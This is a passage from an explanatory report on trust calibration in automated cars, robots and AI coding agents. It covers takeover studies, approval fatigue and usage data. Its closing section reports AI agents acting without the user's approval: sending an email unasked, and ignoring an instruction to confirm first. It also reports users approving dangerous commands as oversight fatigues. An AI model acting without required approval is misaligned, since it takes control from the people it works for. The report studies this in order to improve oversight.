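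A countdown that starts seven minutes ahead is consistent with the inverted U, because the curve describes requests, which interrupt the driver and require her to act, while a countdown requires nothing of her until it runs out. It makes sense to show quiet information early, where the driver can see it without looking up, and then give a single clear request a few seconds before she has to act. The warnings at 28 and 14 seconds in the city experiment were not clearly one or the other, and drivers apparently treated them as requests.

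### Whether predictability improves calibration

Predictable handovers probably make people more comfortable, if the display is easy to see. People like to know when a handover is coming and use the information to plan, although the benefit can be too small to show up in measures of workload. The effect on trust depends on how the handover is made predictable. An explanation in advance may prevent a dip in trust, and two-stage warnings raised trust, but a countdown has made no visible difference. It is unclear whether predictability improves calibration, because higher or steadier trust is an improvement only when the car is reliable enough to justify it.

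An invented example shows why an experiment with one car cannot settle the matter. Drivers estimate how many of 100 roadworks each of two cars will get through by itself. One car manages 90 and the other 50.

| | Capable car (true rate 90) | Limited car (true rate 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without advance information | 75 | 65 |
| Estimate if information improves calibration | 85 | 55 |
| Estimate if information only raises trust | 85 | 75 |

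A researcher who tested only the capable car would see estimates rise from 75 to 85 whether the information improved calibration or only raised trust, and might report better calibration either way. Testing the limited car would distinguish the two. Drivers would overestimate that car by 5 points instead of 15 if the information improved calibration, but by 25 if it only raised trust, which would make the predictable car more dangerous than the unpredictable one.

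The deciding experiment would therefore vary predictability and reliability independently. In a simple version, four groups would drive either a capable or a limited car, with or without advance information. All groups should have the same number of handovers and spend the same time driving by hand, which the researcher can arrange by having the capable car meet more roadworks. Every request to take over should come with the same notice and sounds. To separate the two kinds of predictability, one experiment would vary whether drivers get an explanation of the car's limits, and a second would vary whether they get a countdown.

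Participants should answer the two forecasting questions suggested earlier, about coping and warning, separately for roadworks, ordinary motorway and heavy rain. The researcher should ask about a new route with the display switched off, because a driver could otherwise read the answer from the countdown without having learned what the car can do. A few trust ratings around each handover would separately show whether advance information reduces whiplash.

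Such an experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. In the table, information that improves calibration raises the estimate by 10 points for one car and lowers it by 10 for the other, a difference of 20. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 32 people in each of four groups, or 128 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The second Ulm experiment had 11 to 13 people in each group.

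It would also be worth ending the last drive with one failure that comes without a takeover request, while the countdown still shows several minutes. Forecasts show what drivers believe about the car, but the failure would show whether drivers with the countdown had stopped watching for things it does not cover.

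## Checking trust over days and months of use

A single session mostly measures first impressions. A driver who rates her trust at 65 out of 100 after an hour in a simulator has just been through several handovers and knows researchers are watching her. Six months later, she may have forgotten what the manual said about roadworks, learned to ignore the reminders or stopped using the automation. Trust can also drift when nothing new happens, as it seems to have done in the four months after Qu and colleagues' experiment.

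The fleet measures suggested earlier, such as the share of time on automation and the number of unprompted takeovers, can reveal these changes if researchers follow the same people throughout. Suppose 60 owners rate their trust at 80 and 40 rate it at 50, for an average of 68. If half the less trusting owners stop using the system, the average among the remaining users rises to 72.5, even though nobody's trust has changed.

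Software updates cause a similar problem. The cars in the month-long Autopilot study described below ran 12 software versions between them. A driver's trust may change because she has learned more about the car or because the car now drives differently, so researchers need to log the software version with every takeover and rating.

### Five simulated commutes

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour* (2019), Large, Burnett and colleagues had people make the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. They recruited 52 people, mostly staff and postgraduates at the University of Nottingham. Three dropped out with simulator sickness, and the other 49 (average age 32) completed the week.

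Each trip took about half an hour, including about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway where the Level 3 car could drive itself. Participants could do as they liked while it did, and more than 80 per cent used a phone. The car normally warned them 60 seconds before a handover, then prompted them to take over when 10 seconds remained. On day four, bad weather caused an emergency handover with an alarm and only 10 seconds' notice.

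Drivers completed a trust questionnaire after every trip. Average trust was already 5.4 out of 7 on the first day. It generally rose during the week, showed no drop after the emergency and was highest on day five. (The paper plots the later averages without printing them.)

The evidence for a steady rise is weaker than this suggests. Large and colleagues list significant differences between day two and each of the three days after it, but none between day one and day five. Part of the rise may therefore be a recovery from a dip on the second day. Everyone experienced the emergency, so it is also impossible to tell whether trust would have risen further without it. The emergency did have a lasting effect on how demanding the trip felt, as drivers on day five still rated it as requiring more of their attention than on any of the first three days.

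Some of the extra trust was deserved. By Friday, the car had driven for about an hour and a half without a mistake and had given at least 10 seconds' notice at all five handovers. But five handovers are little evidence that the warnings are reliable. A car that failed to warn its driver one time in three would still give warning at all five handovers about 13 per cent of the time. The road was also the same every day, so drivers learned almost nothing about how the car would perform on other roads.

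Meanwhile, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road during automated driving fell from about a third on Monday to less than a fifth on Friday (p = .001). Level 3 automation permits this, but the driver still has to be able to steer when the car hands back control. On day one, the car drifted on average more than 2 metres left of the lane centre within 3 seconds of the takeover and was still outside its lane after 10 seconds. On days two and three, drivers needed about 8 seconds to get back into the lane. On days four and five, they stayed inside it, though still off-centre.

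Average trust was well above the middle of the scale on the day when people steered worst. A driver's trust rating for the car is no guide to whether they can take over safely. The improvement during the week probably came from practice, partly with the simulator's steering wheel rather than with handovers.

Some drivers had a display that showed whether the car's sensors were working. In the emergency, they had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than drivers without it (p = .001).

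### Limits that drivers read about but never meet

*Trust in automated vehicles* describes a road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 people drove a fixed route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. None had used it before, and all read the relevant section of the owner's manual first. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Large and colleagues cite a similar rise in an earlier study of adaptive cruise control by Beggiato and Krems (2013). Potential limits that drivers in the 2015 study did not encounter on the road disappeared from their mental models of the system.

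A driver's trust can stay level while her understanding of the automation gets worse. Suppose the manual lists roadworks, heavy rain and low sun as the system's limits, but her commute includes only roadworks. After two months, she takes over smoothly at roadworks but has forgotten about low sun. Her overall trust rating might be the same in week three and week eight. Asking her to predict how the system would handle low sun would reveal the gap, and a reminder on the first bright winter morning would probably help more than another page in the manual.

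Fifteen people on one route are a small sample, and the finding comes from a system that requires drivers to watch the road. Drivers who are reading messages see even less of what their car can and cannot do, so they may have less evidence to correct mistaken beliefs about it.

### A month with a partially automated car

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who each borrowed a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot controlled steering and speed, but drivers had to supervise it with their hands on the wheel. If the car sensed no steering force, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver still did not respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

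| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The videos show that drivers became less attentive, although the last two rows suggest the opposite. Around first reminders, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. They also looked away from the road more. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car took stronger action.

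The number of first reminders is also an imperfect measure of inattention, because drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of these reminders. Lockouts are an even weaker guide to the average driver, since one person had 12 of the 16. Mueller and colleagues measured behaviour rather than trust, and these drivers may have come to trust the reminders to regain their attention as much as they trusted the steering.

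*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes 29 people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with MIT. In two groups of ten, distraction and hands-free driving became more likely in the second two weeks. The remaining nine were distracted from the start, for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). This group had newer software and did a lot of highway driving, so the study cannot show which of these, if either, made the difference.

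Tests by the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research body, found the opposite. Drivers did the same experiment before and after a period of everyday use, and their workload appeared to be higher with Level 2 automation than without it. The foundation suggests that they may have been paying more attention to the road. People may supervise a car more carefully in a test session than on the way to work, so it is useful to collect data in both settings.

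### What owners' records can show

Records from owners cover far more driving but include little about what the owners were thinking. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that General Motors' customers used the company's hands-free Super Cruise system for 7.1 million hours on 28.7 million trips in a year. More than half of Super Cruise drivers use it every week. The report gives an average of 24 hands-free minutes per trip, but the totals work out to about 15, presumably because the two figures count trips or hours differently. Anyone who tracks use over time has to keep such definitions constant.

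Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that drivers used the company's supervised self-driving system for nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. In North America, only 2.5 per cent of the system's lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning from the driver monitor. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers were attentive, and it may be right, especially as the monitor now uses a cabin camera. But the Autopilot study shows that people can learn to satisfy a monitor without paying much attention. Tesla also cautions that drivers choose when to switch the system on, and that its fleet comparisons do not account for weather, traffic density or time of day.

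Wang and Zhou (2026) provide the most detailed recent data on takeovers in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, which covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. The recordings came from openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either drive a car or log what its factory system does. After they removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, 6,206 takeovers remained. A fleet operator who treated every takeover as a sign of distrust would therefore mostly be counting routine maneuvers and unclear cases.

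In 65.6 per cent of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The log should therefore record the driver's first movement as well as the moment the system switches off, and it should continue for several seconds afterwards. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five.

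Braking takes a moment to work, so this does not show that taking over made matters worse. In the events with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The data contain no trust ratings, and people who contribute openpilot recordings are probably keener on the technology than most owners.

Owners can also switch off the system's safeguards. Claims Journal (2025) describes an IIHS survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners whose cars had an attention monitor. Of these, 87 per cent kept it on for most or all trips, and the few who turned it off complained about the alerts. Those who did evidently had a low opinion of the monitor, but may have trusted the steering completely.

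The effort of switching a system back on can also affect how often drivers take over. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners, which suggests that drivers are less willing to step in when any steering movement switches off lane-centring. If so, a low number of unprompted takeovers may show only that drivers dislike restarting the system.

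### When handovers become rare

As a car improves, it hands control to its driver less often. The driver trusts it more, with some justification, but gets less practice at taking over. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes.

A driver is unlikely to learn from her own experience that her car can fail without a takeover request. Suppose this happens once in every 50,000 kilometres of automated driving, and she covers 15,000 of those kilometres a year. About three in four drivers like her would see no such failure in a year, just as they would with a perfect car. A manufacturer with 10,000 of these cars on the road would see about 3,000 failures a year, so it could judge much better than any driver how much trust the car deserves.

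Long use may also reduce drivers' confidence in themselves. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study, many users of supervised self-driving said they had grown more at ease with repeated use, and one reported feeling nervous on returning to manual driving. The pasteurisation plant experiments suggest that people choose between automation and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. If drivers do the same, they will use the automation more as their self-confidence falls, even if they have no new reason to trust it.

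There is evidence for each part of this account, but none of these studies followed drivers through months without a handover and then measured the next handover. The Nottingham drivers looked at the road less as the week went on, but they practised a takeover every day and their steering improved. Owners' accounts are closer to the feared case. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* covers a 2022 survey of about 600 frequent users. Many said surprising behaviour by the automation had forced them to take over suddenly, sometimes while they were breaking the rules for using it.

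Fewer handovers can still be safer overall. In the invented figures below, drivers become worse at handovers as they get less practice.

| Handovers per year | Share that go wrong | Expected number that go wrong per year |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1% | 0.52 |
| 12 | 5% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 |

A car that improves from weekly to monthly handovers becomes slightly more dangerous, but one that improves to a single handover a year becomes much safer. Operators therefore need to track bad takeovers both per request and per year or kilometre. Planned practice takeovers on a quiet, clear road could help when handovers are monthly. The car should tell the driver that these are practice, or the driver may think that the request is a false alarm or that the car can't handle clear roads.

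### Repairing trust on purpose

Trust often recovers within a session if the system performs well again. Deliberate trust repair is an attempt to restore it by other means, such as an apology, an explanation or a promise.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the 2025 construction study, a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen for a face fetched foam bricks for 30 students. Their average trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 to 57.0 when the robot failed, then rose to 65.6 after it apologised and asked for a second chance. When its job was to count bricks instead, trust was 74.2 after it succeeded, 54.1 after it failed and 61.8 after it apologised.

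The apology improved the robot's likeability more than its perceived competence. On the delivery task, ratings of warmth and communication recovered to the high 70s, above their starting level. Ratings of competence and consistency, which had fallen to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s. This makes sense because participants had seen the robot apologise but not do the job any better.

Every participant received an apology, so the study cannot show that the apology caused the recovery. Participants might have given a higher rating the second time without one. Among those aged 18 to 24, part of the gain disappeared after a short pause for reflection.

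An apology that restores trust can still make calibration worse. If a failure lowers someone's estimate of a robot's success rate from 75 to 60 per cent and an apology then raises it to 70, the apology has made the estimate less accurate if the true rate is below 65 per cent.

| Robot's true success rate | Estimate after the failure (60%) | Estimate after the apology (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Correct | 10 points too high |
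| 80% | 20 points too low | 10 points too low |

The apology improves calibration for the better robot and worsens it for the weaker one. Because both robots apologise with the same words and sad face, the user can't tell which one she has. If the weaker robot apologises after every failure, she may keep giving it jobs she should do herself.

An explanation can be more useful than an apology because it may tell the user when the failure will happen again, though a false or vague explanation would be no better. If the robot reports that it cannot grip wet bricks, she can stop sending it out in the rain and keep using it on dry days. Her average trust need not rise. This fits the earlier finding that drivers who heard the reason for a takeover felt they understood the car better but did not trust it significantly more.

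A promise to do better is justified only if something has changed, for example if the manufacturer has fixed the fault and tested the fix. If nothing has changed, the system may instead need to lower excessive trust by stating its limits or showing how confident it is. Trust dampening is the construction study's term for this. A designer who measures success by how much trust returns would have no reason to choose it, even when it is the right response.

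### Warning signs in service data

Each of the signs below has more than one possible cause, so the table includes a check to make before changing anything.

| Sign | What to check | Change it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders increase while escalations fall | Whether drivers look away for longer | Monitor the driver's eyes as well as the steering wheel |
| Steering after takeovers gets worse as requests become rarer | Time since each driver's last handover | Planned practice, or more notice |
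| Drivers take over late at a limit they have not met before | Whether they remember that limit | A reminder when the limit is likely to come up |
| Unprompted takeovers cluster at one kind of place | Whether the car would have coped, using simulation | If so, show drivers what the car has detected; if not, make it request a takeover there |
| Use falls after a failure and stays low | Whether the fault remains | After a fix, tell owners what has changed; before one, leave their trust alone |
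| Owners switch off the attention monitor | How many of its alerts are false | Better detection, before louder or more frequent alerts |
| Use rises after the system starts apologising | Whether it fails any less often | If not, replace the apology with information about its limits |

Counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. A fleet that averages 25 late takeovers a month will often have 20 or 30, even when nothing about its drivers has changed. The operator should therefore decide in advance how large an increase will trigger action. It should also adjust the count for the distance driven on automation.

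It should also introduce each change in a randomly chosen half of the cars first. If late takeovers fall only in that half, the change has probably worked. If trust ratings rise there but late takeovers do not fall, the change has made drivers more comfortable without making them readier to take over.

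## Applying the methods to AI agents that stop and ask

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in an online shop's payment software. The agent reads the code, edits three files and asks for permission to run a command, which she gives. A few minutes later it asks whether refunds should go to the customer's card or to store credit, and she chooses the card. It then gives her the finished changes to review.

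The agent has handed her a decision three times, each for a different reason. It asked about the command because its settings required permission, about refunds because her instructions had left something out, and for a review because the work was finished. The question about refunds most resembles a takeover request at a system limit. She learns much less about the agent's ability from a permission prompt that appears before every command, just as pilots learned little from switches that followed a timetable.

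Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 500,000 turns in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked until it stopped. Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13 per cent), ask for missing passwords or access (12 per cent), and get approval (11 per cent). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its questions follow difficulty but doesn't show whether they come at the right moments.

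### What carries over from vehicles and cockpits

The definitions carry over unchanged, and so do the drop in trust and the share recovered. Much like the driver, the user of an agent has to estimate both how likely the agent is to do the task correctly and how likely it is to stop and ask when it should. Several of the measures need changing, however.

| | Car or cockpit | AI agent | Change to the measurement |
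|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds | Usually minutes or hours | Ignore reaction time |
| When errors show | Usually at once | Sometimes days later | Ask about trust again when an error surfaces |
| Range of work | One job in varying conditions | Many unlike tasks | Ask about each kind of task |
| The person's part in a handover | Doing the task | Often only answering or approving | Record what the person inspected |

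Response times can be a misleading measure of how long people spend reviewing. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The median wait for a review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half. A typical change doesn't take ten extra hours to read, so most of the increase was probably time in a queue.

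Errors that users discover late are a bigger problem. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from Reddit forums about AI and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected. In one post, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had missed one. A researcher who had asked about the user's trust when the agent reported success would have missed the fall in trust after the discovery.

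### One agent, many tasks

A driver can learn separately how much to trust the automation in roadworks and on open motorway, but both are driving. The same AI agent may correct grammar and plan a trip, and success at one is weak evidence of how well it will do the other.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to the next. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each in varying order. In every round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on trips and 90 per cent on pictures, so they could compare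 each estimate with the AI's true accuracy.

People carried part of their estimate from one task into the next. When their last estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the pictures expecting 85 per cent would start grammar about 15 to 20 points above someone who had finished expecting 35. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark implied.

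The benchmark is a version of the beta model. It uses each person's forecasts of how they would react to one right or one wrong answer to work out how firmly they held their starting estimate. People adjusted their estimates about half as far as their forecasts implied, although errors in the forecasts would also make them look slow to adjust.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Someone who knows that one system does all three tasks has some reason to expect more of it on the next task after it does well on the last. How much more depends on how strongly real systems' abilities correlate across tasks, and an experiment with scripted accuracy cannot measure that correlation.

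Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer. According to the paper's abstract, self-confidence reduced reliance even when beliefs about the AI were held constant, but the introduction reports no such effect. The study therefore does little to settle whether the self-confidence rule from the plant experiments applies to AI.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed twenty computer science students using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The study used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

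| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent sent the email without showing it first. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have paused. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval.

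The quality of the email may explain part of the fall in trust, because the students also rated it as the least successful task. Quality is a less convincing explanation for why they wanted to be asked, which they rated about two points higher for the email than for any other task. Stakes alone do not explain this either. A student could lose marks by submitting the wrong assignment, but the agent only gave advice about it, and the student could check that advice before acting.

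If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust fell by 0.80 points on the email task and fully recovered on the next one. This could be whiplash, but it could equally be good resolution, because the next task gave the agent nothing to send. Only a second email task would show whether their trust in the agent to send email had recovered.

A survey of working developers seems to show the opposite. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they gave the agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent. But the remaining 70 per cent could partly reflect developers varying autonomy by activity, each in their own way. "Testing" also covers both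 harmless and irreversible actions. The students' ratings suggest that it would be better to ask about specific actions, such as sending an email, than about broad activities.

### Trust over a simulated week

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) report the study closest to the driving-simulator experiments with repeated handovers. They asked 30 students and professionals to imagine using an agent that offered help unprompted, and gave them four written logs, each covering a week with such an agent. Most of the material came from Proactivity-Gym, the team's simulated test environment for these agents. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after reading up to Days 2, 4 and 7.

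In one log, the user tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a language review session to the calendar. On Day 2 it asks, and the user agrees. On Day 4 it adds a session without asking, then reports it. The four logs cover different chores, such as scheduling study sessions and buying groceries, and the agent's work is correct in all of them. They also differ in whether the agent follows the user's instructions about when to act and when to ask.

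Trust stayed high when the agent always followed the user's preference. It declined when the agent repeatedly acted without permission or kept asking after being told to go ahead. When the agent's behaviour was mixed, trust fell by 1.86 points on average after a change for the worse and rose by 1.27 after a change for the better.

These two averages are imperfect measures of loss and recovery, because an agent that behaves badly from the start can gain trust without having lost any. The good-bad-good sequence is a better test. Trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. If trust fell by the average 1.86 points in between, it then regained 46 per cent of the loss.

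Incomplete recovery of trust may be good calibration here, because the agent had ignored an explicit instruction and one correct action afterwards is little evidence that it will not do so again. A user could reasonably trust its scheduling as much as before and have less trust that it will stop and ask, but participants gave only one overall trust rating. The questionnaire also reminded them of their previous rating, which may have encouraged them to report a change.

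People minded unnecessary questions less than unauthorised actions. When the user wanted to approve everything, participants chose incomplete work from an agent that asked over complete work from one that did not in 68.3 per cent of comparisons. When the user had delegated fully, participants chose incomplete work from an agent that went ahead over complete work from one that asked needlessly in only 15 per cent of comparisons. Mittal and colleagues similarly found that unnecessary questions scored only 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness.

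Simulated users cannot yet replace people in this kind of study. Oh and colleagues also had AI models rate how much a user would trust each agent. Those ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the agent did the work, but at only 0.23 with whether it acted or asked as the user preferred.

### Delegating again after a failure

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. Each person read five scenarios about different kinds of failure. For each one, they reported whether they had experienced that kind of failure, then rated how serious and noticeable it was and how likely they would be to delegate again.

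People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. They also considered it less serious and easier to notice. They may have learned to handle it, or experienced a milder version than the one in the scenario.

The choice of participants could also have produced this result. All of them were frequent users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. Participants also rated a written scenario, so their answers do not show how those who had experienced a failure behaved afterward. A usage log would show this if it recorded how often each person delegated the same kind of task in the weeks after a failure.

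Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the simulated week, because people who only imagine a failure may overestimate how much it would put them off.

People tended to rate the kinds of failure they considered more serious as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across 23 kinds). They rated taking consequential actions without asking as both serious and hard to notice. If they are right, users learn mostly from minor failures and may trust an agent too much even after long experience.

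People also recall failures poorly without examples. Before reading the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and together they named 14 of the 23 kinds. When they read examples, every kind was recognised from experience by at least one participant. Researchers who ask users about past failures should therefore provide examples.

### What usage records show

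Records of real use don't rely on what people imagine or remember. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without closer supervision, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while one who has turned approval off can only interrupt. Interruptions per hour of work done without step-by-step approval would be a fairer measure than interruptions per turn.

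Interrupting an agent is equivalent to taking over from an automated car unprompted, and can have as many causes. In 32 per cent of cases, people interrupted to supply missing context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, people already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to switch off approval from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

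Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers over time, which largely avoids this problem. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

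The team thinks the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Its evidence is that comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. But reviewers comment mostly to point out problems, so if the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read just as carefully. The team acknowledges that it had no measure of code quality.

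### Earned trust or fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans. Anthropic was explaining why it would replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that users read the prompts carelessly. The 97 per cent approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if only 3 requests in 100 deserved refusal.

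An invented example shows what the approval rate hides. Each row describes 1,000 requests.

| | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 20 |
| Later: better agent, same care | 25 | 20 | 10 | 97% | 5 |
| Later: same agent, tired user | 100 | 25 | 5 | 97% | 75 |

The number of bad requests that get through distinguishes the last two rows. But checking less is not always a mistake. If the better agent's user refused only 5 of the 25 bad requests, 20 would get through, as many as in the first month, but with less effort.

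Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Fatigue may not be the only cause, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect another. Testing the same people again after a break would help separate the two explanations, because fatigue should lift with rest while a belief that the agent is safe should mostly remain.

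Researchers can also tell the two apart by asking users, "If you read the next 100 requests closely, how many would you refuse?" A second person then checks a random sample of requests the user has already answered. In the example above, the answers would distinguish between three users who all approve 97 per cent of requests.

| Bad requests the user expects in 100 | Bad requests the checker finds in 100 | Likely reason for approving so many |
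|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Earned trust |
| 2 or 3 | 10 | Misplaced trust |
| 10 | 10 | Fatigue or lack of time |

Some developers in the survey resemble the last of these users. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may hear of more problems and also approve more.

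Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often approved some actions without close review. The figure for the rest was 67 per cent, and the difference was not significant. A study of approval fatigue should therefore test permission prompts and finished work separately, because developers who review code carefully may still approve actions without checking them closely.

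The checker's sample has to be large enough to contain some bad requests. If 2.5 per cent of requests are bad, a sample of 400 will contain about ten, but a sample of 40 will often contain none. The checker should also review the sample again a few weeks later, since some requests will seem harmless until their effects appear.
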